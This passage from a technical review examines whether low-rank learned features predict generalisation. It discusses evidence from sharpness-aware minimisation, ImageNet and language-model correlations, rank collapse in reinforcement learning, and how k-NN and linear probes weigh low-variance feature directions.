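The reason SAM improves generalisation is also unsettled. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) reports that training with random perturbations of the same length as SAM's performs about as well as ordinary training, so disturbing the weights is not enough to produce the improvement. It also notes that the sharpness of the final solution does not consistently account for SAM's results.

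One rival account concerns which features a network learns. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) studied a simplified SAM on data with one easy and one hard feature, and found that it represented the hard feature much better than ordinary training did. The hard feature carries more relative weight at the perturbed weights, so the update emphasises it more, even though the ratio of the unperturbed weights hardly changes. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) cites recent experiments in which SAM captured atypical patterns that ordinary training tended to miss.

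A training method could lower a network's rank while teaching it more kinds of feature. An easy feature may be spread redundantly over hundreds of directions, while a hard one may need only one or two. A method that strengthened the hard feature and removed most of the redundancy would lower the threshold rank and still leave the network with more useful information. No experiment described here has measured both effects in the same network, so this explanation is only a possibility.

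### Low-rank features that generalise worse

Low-rank features are clearly worse in some cases. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) built one such case from MNIST in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* by writing a code for the correct digit into the first ten pixels of each training image. A network could then classify the training images by reading the code or by recognising the digit. The code was random in the test images.

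A four-layer fully connected network was trained on images of digits that each carried a code for the correct label, then tested on images with random codes. When every layer learned, the network fitted the training set perfectly, concentrated its last-layer features in ten directions and scored 10.0% on the test set. When only the last layer learned and the earlier layers kept their random initial weights, the features used many more directions and the network scored 74.4%. A network that reads the code and ignores the image would be expected to score about 10%, because a random code matches the true digit one time in ten. The low rank came from discarding the image, which the network did not need to fit the training labels.

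Nam and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison on other tasks. Their measure, $\mathcal{D}_{LR}$, compares the last-layer features with the network's outputs. It is 0 when the features use only the directions that the outputs need, with equal strength, and approaches 1 as the two diverge, so a low value means a low rank.

| Network and data | Training | $\mathcal{D}_{LR}$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
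| Fully connected, label-encoded MNIST | All layers | 0.009 | 10.0% |
| Fully connected, label-encoded MNIST | Last layer only | 0.63 | 74.4% |
| Convolutional, ordinary MNIST | All layers | 0.043 | 99.1% |
| Convolutional, ordinary MNIST | Last layer only | 0.51 | 96.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | True labels | 0.031 | 95.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Fully shuffled labels | 0.034 | 9.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | With batch normalisation | 0.073 | 72.0% |
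| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Without batch normalisation | 0.66 | 21.7% |

Lower rank goes with much better accuracy for VGG-16, slightly better accuracy for ordinary MNIST and much worse accuracy for label-encoded MNIST. The two ResNets have nearly identical ranks, but one was trained on meaningless labels and performs no better than guessing. A network can compress its inputs into ten directions even if those directions don't correspond to anything real.

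Label-encoded MNIST and shuffled labels are artificial, and in both the training labels mislead the network about the test set. Low-dimensional features can also fail on ordinary images. Petrini (2023) reports that fully connected networks classify images worse when they learn features than when they stay close to a linear model on fixed features, and attributes this to the sparser representations that feature learning can produce. Modern architectures benefit from feature learning on similar data. Sparsity is not the same as low rank, so this evidence is only indirect, but it suggests that a compact representation helps only when the architecture leads the network to keep the right information.

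### What the dissociation implies

A fall in rank is not evidence that a change to the training method has improved generalisation. Choosing the setting with the lowest rank does not identify the best setting either. Among the ASAM networks, this rule gives rho = 4.0, which has a test error of 10.64%, worse than ordinary training. Among the GAM networks, it gives rho = 0.8, which is better than ordinary training but not the best.

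The low rank may still be useful for storage and search. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that features with a lower rank take less space to store and are faster to search, because a few principal components can replace the full vector. They cite the developers of the image generator DALL·E 2, who used SAM to train the model that produces its image features. The lower rank let the developers compress the features with principal component analysis and cut the number of tokens that the generator had to predict by a factor of three.

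## Does rank predict performance when many different models are compared?

Rank predicts performance within some groups of models, but the sign and strength of the relation depend on the group. Accuracy rises with the participation ratio of the last layer among 52 ImageNet classifiers, but falls with it among eight language models fine-tuned for a two-way classification task. In reinforcement learning, researchers found a positive relation in a narrow set of training runs, but it disappeared in a broader set. A rank of only a few directions is a more dependable warning sign than a moderate difference in rank between two networks.

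### Image classifiers

Yadav took 52 classifiers, already trained on ImageNet, from the software library torchvision. They belong to 13 architecture families, have between 1.2 million and 306 million parameters, and range in accuracy from 58.1% to 85.8%. Yadav ran 2,000 images through each network, computed the participation ratio of the centred features at every layer, and correlated several summary figures with accuracy. The main ones are the participation ratio at the last layer, $d_L$, and the total compression from the first layer to the last:

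$C = \log\left(\frac{d_L}{d_1}\right)$

A network whose participation ratio falls from 100 at the first layer to 10 at the last has C = −2.3. Stronger compression makes C more negative.

Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so the table also gives partial correlations, which adjust for size. Yadav computed these by predicting both the summary figure and the accuracy from the logarithm of the parameter count, then correlating the errors of the two predictions.

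| Figure correlated with accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNet, adjusted for size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, last layer | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Total compression C | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.72 |
| Highest participation ratio at any layer | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Lowest participation ratio at any layer | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
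| Number of layers | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Yadav calls the last-layer ratio the strongest predictor of accuracy, which holds for the adjusted CIFAR-10 figures but not for ImageNet, where compression has the strongest correlation with or without the adjustment. Before the adjustment, the number of layers predicts ImageNet accuracy almost as well as compression does. For the CIFAR-10 columns, Yadav ran the same networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The main text does not explain how Yadav scored networks with 1,000 ImageNet outputs on ten CIFAR-10 classes, so these columns are weak evidence about transfer.

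It may seem contradictory that accurate networks have a higher rank at the last layer and also compress more. But compression depends on the first layer as well as the last. Writing a for accuracy,

$\mathrm{cov}(C, a) = \mathrm{cov}(\log d_L, a) - \mathrm{cov}(\log d_1, a)$

The left side is negative. The first term on the right is presumably positive, since $d_L$ rises with accuracy, so the second must be larger. More accurate networks therefore tend to have a much higher participation ratio in the first layer. For example, if the ratio falls from 20 to 10 in one network and from 100 to 20 in a more accurate one, the more accurate network ends with twice the rank but still compresses fivefold instead of twofold. The first-layer ratio probably depends a good deal on design choices, such as the number of channels, so compression partly reflects the architecture.

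The adjustment controls for the number of parameters but not for the architecture family, the training recipe or the width of the last layer. Networks from the same family usually share most of these, so 52 networks from 13 families provide much less evidence than 52 independent networks would.

Yadav also trained 11 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the training set). Accuracy again rose with the last-layer ratio, from 84.0% at a ratio of 1.9 to 95.3% at 4.2. However, three of these architectures reached lower accuracy in a separate experiment in the same paper.

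| Network | Accuracy, first experiment | Participation ratio | Accuracy, second experiment | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 4.1 | 86.8% | 9.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 3.8 | 85.9% | 9.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.3% | 4.2 | 88.4% | 10.0 |

Between two versions of the same architecture, the more accurate one has less than half the participation ratio of the other. This is the opposite of the relation between different architectures, unless the two experiments measured different layers.

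### Rank and intrinsic dimension

Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer were more accurate. This does not necessarily contradict the 52-network result, because estimates of intrinsic dimension usually rely on distances between near neighbours and so describe the local shape of the cloud of representations, while the participation ratio describes its overall spread.

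A classifier can place each of 1,000 classes in its own tight cluster and spread the clusters evenly. If the layer is wide enough, the cluster centres span 999 directions of equal variance, so the participation ratio is close to 999. But each point's nearest neighbours lie within its own cluster, which may vary in only a few directions. Such a network classifies well with a very high participation ratio and a very low intrinsic dimension, so the two findings can both be right.

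### Does changing the rank change the accuracy?

Yadav argues from two interventions that the relation is causal. In the first, Yadav added random noise to the penultimate-layer features of three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the participation ratio and the accuracy. At the highest noise level reported, the ratio rose by 219 in ResNet-18 and 217 in ResNet-34, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points in ResNet-18 and 1.7 in ResNet-34. In DenseNet-121, the ratio rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Across all networks and noise levels, the change in ratio and the change in accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. On ResNet-18, four kinds of noise each gave a correlation of −0.91 or stronger.

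Noise raises the participation ratio and lowers accuracy through separate effects, so this is weak evidence about rank. It raises the ratio by adding variance in every direction. It lowers accuracy by moving a photograph's features away from their usual position, sometimes across the classifier's boundary into the wrong class.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has 512 features and the ten classes vary along nine directions, with a variance of 4 in each. The classifier computes ten weighted sums of the features, so it responds to at most ten directions and ignores at least 502. Suppose also that those ten include the nine class directions, and that noise adds a variance of 0.36 in each direction.

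| Where the noise goes | Participation ratio | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 9 | None |
| All 512 directions | 205 | Falls |
| Only the 502 that the classifier ignores | 225 | None |
| Only the 10 that the classifier uses | 9.2 | Falls exactly as much as with noise in all 512 |

Noise can greatly raise the rank without reducing accuracy, or reduce accuracy while barely changing the rank. Using four kinds of noise does not help, because all four damage the features the classifier needs.

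The direction of the effect is also a problem for the causal claim, because a higher ratio went with better accuracy among the 52 classifiers but with worse accuracy in the noise experiment. Yadav attributes DenseNet-121's collapse to its many shortcut connections, which would spread the disturbance through the network. This explanation seems doubtful because the noise enters at the penultimate layer, after those connections.

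The second intervention projects the penultimate features onto their strongest principal components and discards the rest. The table gives the results for ResNet-18.

| Variance kept | Components | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 48 | −0.03 |
| 95% | 16 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 9 | −0.05 |
| 80% | 8 | −3.02 |
| 70% | 7 | −5.18 |

Across the three networks, keeping 95% of the variance lowered accuracy by 0.03 points on average. This shows only that the discarded directions were not needed to tell these ten classes apart. The sudden loss of accuracy from nine components to eight fits this reading, because ten class means span nine directions. Yadav treats the result as the second half of a two-way causal link, in which a lower participation ratio is an improvement, but accuracy did not improve.

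### Language models

Yadav found a correlation of the opposite sign in language models. Eight encoder models, which turn a whole text into a representation, learned to label sentences as positive or negative in the SST-2 task. The correlation between last-layer participation ratio and accuracy was −0.96, or −0.90 after adjusting for size. The ratio was 1.27 for the best model, ELECTRA-base (95.3% accuracy), and 4.43 for the worst, BERT-tiny (83.5%). The correlation was −0.94 across four models on MNLI, a three-way classification task.

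Neural collapse is a partial explanation, because it drives the participation ratio towards one less than the number of classes, which is 1 for SST-2, 2 for MNLI and 999 for ImageNet. As classifiers improve, the ratio would therefore fall towards its target on the language tasks and rise towards it on ImageNet. Neural collapse doesn't explain why the CIFAR-10 networks with ratios nearest to 9 were the less accurate ones. But it suggests that the best rank for a last layer depends on the task, so a correlation found on one task may not hold on another.

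Yadav also reports that compression predicts "representation quality" in 15 text-generating models, with a correlation of 0.69. In that experiment, however, quality means the last-layer participation ratio, $d_L$, not accuracy on any task. Since $d_L$ is also the numerator of the ratio inside C, some correlation is almost guaranteed, and the result gives no evidence about performance.

In a larger language-model study, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models based on the design of OLMo, an open language model. They varied the number of parameters from 4 million to 75 million, not counting embeddings, and the amount of training text from 8 billion to 128 billion tokens. They also varied the batch size, weight decay and learning rate.

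Kulkarni and colleagues mainly studied the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's last hidden vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is a weight matrix, not a representation, so its rank is the same whatever text the model reads. They found little correlation between its entropy rank and that of the final-layer representations. The representations varied little across training settings and did not account for the differences in performance. Evidence about the unembedding matrix therefore does not apply to learned features.

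For the weight matrix, they describe effective rank as "predictive but not deterministic". Models with a higher rank generally had a lower loss on text like their training data, but there were many exceptions:

- Models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5 had ranks from 40 to 80 (apparently percentages of the largest possible rank).
- Models with 4 million parameters and a loss of about 6.5 had ranks from 10 to 80.
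- The worst models were not those with the lowest rank. They had very high learning rates.
- Many models with a high rank and a poor loss had trained on few tokens in large batches.

A training setting can distort the relation, as in the last exception. When the number of tokens is fixed, larger batches mean fewer updates, so these models had probably stayed close to their random initial weights, which have a high rank. Kulkarni and colleagues found that larger batches consistently raised the rank without reliably improving performance, and that lower weight decay reduced the rank with inconsistent effects on performance.

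Rank predicted performance less well on other tests. The loss on familiar text predicted the loss on unfamiliar text better than rank did. After further training on computer code, models of similar rank had very different losses, and how much of their original training they forgot was largely unrelated to rank.

The 108 models also cast doubt on the earlier view that a low-rank unembedding matrix causes small Pythia models to get worse towards the end of a long training run. In Pythia-14M, the loss did rise as the rank dropped sharply. But when Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model that differed only in how it arranges attention, its rank did not drop sharply and its loss did not rise. A variant trained on fewer tokens in smaller batches ended with a much lower rank than that model, but its loss did not rise either.

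Extreme rank collapse mattered in one test, which reduced the precision of the stored weights to save memory. Some of the smallest models, trained with low weight decay, had performed well despite extremely low rank, but they became much worse at the lower precision. The collapse had made them fragile, and this did not show in the ordinary loss.

### The original link in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has produced both the strongest case that low rank is harmful and the most thorough attempt to test that claim. Kumar and colleagues studied value networks, which estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring and learn partly from their own earlier estimates, a procedure called bootstrapping. They measured the srank of the penultimate layer as the networks learned to play Atari games, control simulated bodies and solve small grid mazes.

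After an initial period of learning, the srank fell steeply, and the agent's returns (the total reward it collects) generally fell with it. When Atari agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded games, only 20 to 100 of the 512 possible directions remained active. When agents learned while playing, more training updates per move made the rank collapse earlier and the returns worse.

Kumar and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. The last layer of a value network is linear, so with fewer feature directions it can fit fewer sets of values. In the mazes, where the correct values are known, the error of the best linear fit from the features to them rose as the rank collapsed. Control experiments suggested that bootstrapping caused the collapse. The rank did not collapse when a network learned from the rewards that an agent had collected, but it still collapsed when the researchers restarted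 the network from fresh weights at every round of bootstrapping.

They then tried to prevent the collapse with a penalty on the features, added to the training loss:

$\mathcal{L}_p = \sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values of the feature matrix, so the penalty is small when all directions have similar strength. In offline training, the penalty improved DQN, a standard algorithm for learning action values, on all 16 Atari games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an algorithm designed for offline learning, on 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. For agents that learned while playing, the median score of the Rainbow algorithm rose by 20.6% with the penalty, but that of DQN fell by 11.5%.

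The offline gains are the best evidence in this section that raising the rank can improve performance. But the penalty also limits the largest singular value, and therefore the size of the features, which may itself improve performance. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

### What happened in a broader sweep

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested whether the link holds more generally. They also measured srank at the penultimate layer, and focused on offline DQN. Their main Atari experiments varied in length and number of settings.

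| Experiment | Examples per update | Updates | Settings compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 256 | 2 million | 4 learning rates |
| Small batches | 32 | 100 million | 3 learning rates |
| Long learning-rate sweep | 256 | 20 million | 12 learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Long interventions | 256 | 20 million | 128 settings of activation function, dataset size, extra losses and others |

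Gulcehre and colleagues found that agents with a higher rank scored better in a narrow sweep, with one algorithm, batches of 32 and a small range of learning rates. When they pooled more kinds of model and a wider range of settings, the relation disappeared and almost reversed. Some runs in the broad pool had a collapsed rank but scored as well as the best runs of the narrow sweep, while others had a high rank and played poorly.

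Part of the reason is that rank does not move in one direction as an agent learns. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in networks with ReLU units:

1. The srank drops within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, and then slowly starts to rise. The agent learns simple behaviours that score poorly.
2. The rank rises further and usually levels off, while the agent learns complex behaviours that score well.
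3. In some runs the rank collapses again, often to 1, and the score often collapses too.

A low rank can therefore mean that the agent has barely begun to learn or that its learning has broken down. In the long learning-rate sweep, the rank was lowest at both ends, where agents with small learning rates were still in phase 1 and those with large ones had reached phase 3. The phases an agent goes through also depend on the data. On the game IceHockey, where the recorded player was poor, the agent never left phase 1, but on MsPacman it went through all three.

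### Which settings raise the rank without raising the score

The activation function strongly affects the relation between rank and performance. Gulcehre and colleagues trained agents with 256 combinations of settings on two games, Asterix and Gravitar, some with ReLU units and some with tanh. The table gives the average score of the runs in the top quarter by rank minus the average score of the other runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

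| Game | ReLU runs | tanh runs | All runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.112 ± 0.040 | −0.005 ± 0.006 | 0.005 ± 0.019 |
| Gravitar | 1.105 ± 0.256 | 0.242 ± 0.167 | 0.496 ± 0.141 |

On Asterix, ReLU agents with a high rank score clearly better, but this relation does not hold for tanh agents. The correlation pooled across all agents is close to zero, which hides the relation among ReLU agents.

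Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the srank at the end of training by about 67 on average, and lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced it by about 54. No other change moved it by more than about 15; sharpness-aware minimisation lowered it by about 10. Pooling tanh agents with ReLU agents therefore adds many points with high rank and ordinary scores, which weakens any relation between rank and score that exists among the ReLU agents alone.

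Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not measure the effect of rank itself. No one can set a trained network's rank directly and leave everything else unchanged, so they compared runs that happened to have high or low ranks. Such runs may also differ in weight size, number of dead units and other properties that affect the score. They also checked whether pooling the data had hidden or reversed a trend present in every subgroup (Simpson's paradox), and found no consistent trend across subgroups.

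Several experiments changed the rank and the score separately:

- An extra loss called CURL trains the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same screen. With a large weight on it, the rank no longer collapsed, but the agents played worse.
- Agents trained to imitate the recorded player kept a much higher rank than DQN agents but earned lower returns. They also coped less well with shifted or rescaled images.
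- In one set-up, a frozen copy of an agent kept playing while the agent continued to learn from its games. With targets that did not rely on bootstrapping, the rank rose and the score still dropped.
- On DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional tasks that require memory, neither the pooled runs nor any single algorithm showed a strong correlation between rank and score.

Gulcehre and colleagues also tried using rank to choose the best of the 12 learning rates without playing the game. They measured regret, how far the chosen agent falls short of the best one. (One sentence in the paper defines the scale the other way round, but the discussion treats lower values as better.) After 2 million updates, choosing the highest rank gave an average regret of 0.24, against 0.45 for choosing the fewest dead units. After 20 million, rank gave 0.40 and dead units 0.25. The standard errors are around 0.1,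 so the reversal is uncertain, but it fits the three phases, because most of the agents have collapsed late in training and differences in rank between them mean little.

### A pooled correlation in walking robots

A small robotics study shows the same problem more clearly. Tommaselli and colleagues compared plain networks with SimBa networks, which use normalisation and shortcut connections, and also measured jitter, the rapid trembling of the robot's joints. Across ten policies for controlling Spot in simulation, those with a higher entropy rank of the Jacobian tended to have less jitter (rank correlation −0.65).

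Five of the ten policies were plain and five were SimBa, and the SimBa policies had both a higher Jacobian rank and less jitter. The pooled correlation between rank and jitter may therefore reflect only the difference between the designs, and it is no longer significant at the 5% level if one policy is left out. The correlation was −0.10 within the plain networks and +0.40 within the SimBa networks. With five policies in each group, neither figure is reliable, but they give no sign that raising the rank within one design reduces jitter.

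Feature rank did not predict performance any more consistently. On flat ground, SimBa networks had higher feature ranks than plain ones on all three robots tested. In the environment used to prepare policies for the physical Spot, SimBa networks had lower feature ranks (10.8 to 13.3, against 19.2 to 23.0 for plain networks), but their policies still moved more smoothly. When Tommaselli and colleagues doubled the number of training passes over each batch of experience, which is known to destabilise training, the feature rank of the SimBa networks rose by about 25% but their reward for a steady gait did not improve.

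### Extreme collapse

The evidence is more consistent for very low ranks. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) survey work on networks that lose the ability to keep learning. They conclude from experiments by Gulcehre and colleagues that the general link between rank and score depends on settings such as the learning rate and activation function. However, a collapse to a very small rank at the end of training is a reliable sign that an agent has failed to fit its data.

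Dead units explain much of this, because a layer's rank cannot exceed the number of active units. Gulcehre and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches killed more units and lowered the rank, but that scores suffered only when the rank was severely low. Timing also matters, because the early collapse in phase 1 does no lasting harm and most dead units appear only in phase 3.

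Moalla and colleagues found a similar pattern in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which directly adjusts the probabilities of an agent's actions. PPO makes several training passes over each batch of experience and clips the training signal to keep each action's probability close to its old value. The threshold rank of the policy network declined in five of six Atari games. Performance collapsed in three of those games and in three of four simulated robot tasks. With more passes over each batch, the rank fell faster and performance collapsed sooner. In the Atari game Phoenix, the separate network that estimates future reward still had a high rank when the policy failed, so the failure came from the policy network.

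They explain why a collapsed policy becomes unstable. Suppose only one unit in the last hidden layer is still active. The features of any two situations x and y are then single numbers, related by

$\phi(y) = \alpha\,\phi(x)$

An update that makes an action more likely in x changes the same weights that determine its probability in y. If $\alpha$ is positive, the action also becomes more likely in y, even after clipping has stopped the updates from y itself. If $\alpha$ is negative, the action becomes less likely in y. Clipping can no longer keep the policy close to its old version, and the policy may deteriorate further. The network also becomes less able to fit new targets, so it does not recover.

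Moalla and colleagues state that rank is linked to performance mainly around the point of collapse, not throughout training. While the representation was rich, rank had no significant correlation with how far probabilities moved beyond the clipping limit. On Atari, the trouble seemed to begin at single-digit ranks, which they suggest is connected to the size of the action space, since these games offer eight or more actions. This threshold may therefore not apply to other tasks.

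Their interventions also support distinguishing collapse from moderate differences in rank. A penalty on how far the features move within each round of updates raised the rank, and agents in Phoenix and NameThisGame no longer collapsed. In the same two games, sharing layers between the policy network and the network that estimates future reward removed the highest ranks as well as the lowest. The agents then had low but not collapsed ranks, and the returns of the worst runs rose. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing the layers collapsed the rank completely, and performance also collapsed.

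## Do low-rank intermediate features transfer better under k-NN?

In the main experiment on this question, SAM lowered the rank of a network's middle-layer features, and those features gave better k-NN classification on other datasets. The experiment does not show that the lower rank caused the improvement, because SAM also changes the features in other ways. Across a large collection of image models, those with higher-rank features tend to have better k-NN accuracy.

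### The transfer experiment

Andriushchenko and colleagues used the ResNet-18 networks from their study of SAM. They took features from the third of the four blocks, where they had also measured the rank, and classified images from a different dataset by a vote among the 10 nearest neighbours. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 classified CIFAR-10 images, and vice versa. According to the text, the Tiny ImageNet networks classified CIFAR-100 images, but the matching plot is labelled CIFAR-10. The researchers measured the k-NN error during training for each value of rho and both training recipes.

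Most transfer studies use features from the penultimate layer, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether features from the earlier third block are useful on other datasets at all. They conclude that these features are suitable for transfer, with "completely non-trivial performance". Non-trivial is a low standard, since guessing gives an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100. They also claim that SAM produces "more generalizable features" at this block. Neither claim implies that a lower rank improves transfer.

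They describe the test error on the training task as U-shaped in rho and the fall in rank as monotonic, but do not say how the k-NN error changes with rho. If the k-NN error is lowest at a moderate rho and rises again while the rank keeps falling, a lower rank does not reliably mean better transfer. If the k-NN error keeps falling after the test error has started to rise, rank tracks transfer better than it tracks generalisation.

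Even a perfect match between the two curves would not show whether rank was the cause. Rho controls SAM's other effects on the network as well as the rank, and no run changes the rank at a fixed rho. The closest causal test is the bottleneck experiment on MS-COCO, which lowered the rank without SAM and barely changed retrieval performance. Retrieval is also a nearest-neighbour task, since it matches each photograph to the most similar caption, but the bottleneck constrained the last layer, not an intermediate one.

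The datasets also limit the conclusion, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ little except in their classes. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, analysed a two-layer classifier and found that its features separate unseen classes better when the inputs resemble the training classes, while features of unrelated inputs remain indistinguishable. A CIFAR-10 network may therefore transfer well to the vehicles in CIFAR-100 and poorly to the trees, and a single error rate over all 100 classes would hide this difference. The conclusion may not carry over to satellite images or medical scans.

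### Balanced learning as a rival explanation

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Jacob Springer, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Aditi Raghunathan give a different reason why SAM might improve transfer. A network trained without SAM tends to learn the easiest feature that predicts the label and to neglect harder ones. They argue that SAM weakens this tendency, so the network also learns features that a later task may need.

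They tested this on four datasets in which two features are correlated in the training images. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, hair colour is the easy feature and gender the hard one. In Waterbirds, the type of bird is easy and the background is hard. The other two combine a handwritten digit (easy) with a CIFAR-10 photograph or a picture of clothing (hard).

After training, they fitted a separate linear probe for each feature on a small dataset in which the two features were uncorrelated, so the gender probe could not succeed by relying on hair colour. The table gives the error rates, averaged over four runs.

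| Dataset | Easy feature, ordinary training | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, ordinary training | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digit and photograph | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Digit and clothing | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

On CelebA, SAM lowered the hard feature's error by 5.8 points but lowered the ordinary test error by only 0.4 points, from 4.7% to 4.3%. SAM can therefore improve features much more than it improves accuracy on the training task. The evidence that SAM balances easy and hard features is less consistent, because the easy feature improved more than the hard one on Waterbirds and on the digit-and-clothing images. On the digit-and-clothing images, the hard feature's 1.1-point gain was also smaller than the 1.9-point standard deviation between runs with ordinary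 training.

To study the mechanism, Springer and colleagues built a small network with separate outputs for an easy feature, $\Phi_e$, and a hard one, $\Phi_h$. The network adds them with weights $v_e$ and $v_h$, and its label y is 1 or −1. For one example, the gradient for the earlier layers is, apart from its sign and a factor of y,

$s\left(-y(v_e\Phi_e + v_h\Phi_h)\right)\left(v_e\nabla\Phi_e + v_h\nabla\Phi_h\right)$

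where s is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The first factor determines how much the example counts, and the second determines how fast each feature learns. SAM computes this gradient at perturbed weights, where $v_h$ is larger relative to $v_e$. As a result, an example that the easy feature classifies correctly and the hard feature does not still counts, and the hard feature takes larger steps. When Springer and colleagues imposed either effect alone, the hard feature's error fell. With both, it matched that of the simplified SAM they were studying.

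They also trained networks on several styles of image and fitted a linear probe on a style the networks had not seen. On clip art in OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, accuracy was 71.6% with ordinary training and 74.5% with SAM. SAM also did better on the other styles.

This account could explain the CIFAR result without rank playing a role. A CIFAR-10 network might recognise ships mainly by the water around them. If SAM led it to learn hull shape too, its features would be more useful for CIFAR-100, whether or not the rank fell. But Springer and colleagues used linear probes instead of k-NN and did not report rank, so their study does not establish that balancing caused the k-NN improvement. Later theory also complicates the account. *Minor First, Major Last* analysed a two-layer linear network in which gradient descent always ends up following the dominant feature, while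 one version of SAM can end up following any feature, or none, depending on the initial weights.

### How k-NN and linear probes treat weak directions

k-NN is a sensible measure of transfer. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, found that a plain k-NN evaluation outperformed existing metrics for predicting transfer, and that none of those metrics worked well in every setting. But k-NN is much less sensitive than a linear probe to the low-variance directions that distinguish a high threshold rank from a low one.

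Take two inputs at random, with feature vectors h and h′. Along one principal component with variance $\lambda_i$, the average squared difference between them is $2\lambda_i$. Adding up the components gives

$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - h'\|^2 = 2\sum_i \lambda_i$

The average squared distance is therefore twice the total variance, and each component contributes in proportion to its variance. Dropping the components that hold the last 1% of the variance removes 1% of the average squared distance, which shortens a typical distance by about 0.5%.

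Suppose a layer has 30 directions with variance 3.3 each and one weak direction with variance 1, where every input of class A has the value 1 and every input of class B has the value −1. The 30 strong directions hold 99% of the variance, so the threshold rank is 30 and doesn't count the only direction that separates the classes.

The average squared distance is 198 between two inputs of the same class and 202 between inputs of different classes. If the strong directions follow a normal distribution, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 51 across pairs. This is much larger than the difference of 4 between the averages, so k-NN does little better than guessing. A linear probe can still separate the classes perfectly by putting all its weight on the weak direction.

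If a feature is divided by 1,000, an unregularised linear probe can multiply the feature's weight by 1,000 and make the same predictions. k-NN has no weights to adjust, so the feature contributes almost nothing to the distances between examples.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, limits how far a probe can magnify a weak direction, but the limit can be very loose. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, scaled every feature vector to length 1 and fitted a probe by least squares with a small penalty of 0.001. Such a penalty multiplies the weight along a direction with singular value $\sigma_i$ by

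$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + 0.001}$

With 50,000 training images, the squared singular values add up to 50,000. A direction that holds one fifty-millionth of that total still keeps half its weight. The probe can therefore use directions far too weak to count towards a 99% threshold.

Arputharaj and colleagues found that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value correlated with linear-probe accuracy on four of six datasets, but with k-NN the correlation was close to zero on three of those four. They attribute the linear-probe correlation mainly to the numerical method used to fit the probe rather than to the quality of the features.

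### When weak directions decide the neighbours

The 1% figure is an average over all pairs of inputs, but k-NN uses only the closest pairs. Two neighbours are close because their coordinates along the strong directions nearly match, so the weak directions can account for a much larger share of the distance between them.

How much weak directions affect the choice of nearest neighbour depends on how many strong directions there are. Suppose 50,000 inputs have normally distributed features with a total variance of 100. Two strong directions share 99% of the variance equally, and 100 weak directions share the other 1%. For an input near the centre of the cloud, the closest match in the two strong directions is at a squared distance of about 0.002, while the weak directions add about 2. The weak directions therefore largely decide which input is the nearest neighbour, although they contribute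 only 1% of the average squared distance.

With 30 strong directions, however, two inputs are unlikely to agree closely in all of them. Even the nearest of 50,000 inputs typically has a squared distance about a third of the average, and the weak directions contribute only about 3% of the nearest input's squared distance.

Changing the neighbours does not always change the classification. In the two-direction example, about 500 inputs lie within a distance of 1 of the central input in the strong directions, compared with a typical distance of 14 between inputs. If the class depends only on the strong directions, almost all 500 have the same label, so it does not matter which ones vote. If the class depends on the weak directions, k-NN is more accurate when those directions influence the choice of neighbours.

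### Removing directions from a fixed network

One way to separate rank from the effects of SAM is to leave the network unchanged and discard principal components from its features. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to 92.5% test accuracy. They standardised the activations at each of its eight residual blocks, kept only the first d principal components, and compared three classifiers on them: 10-NN, nearest class mean, and a linear support vector machine (a kind of linear probe).

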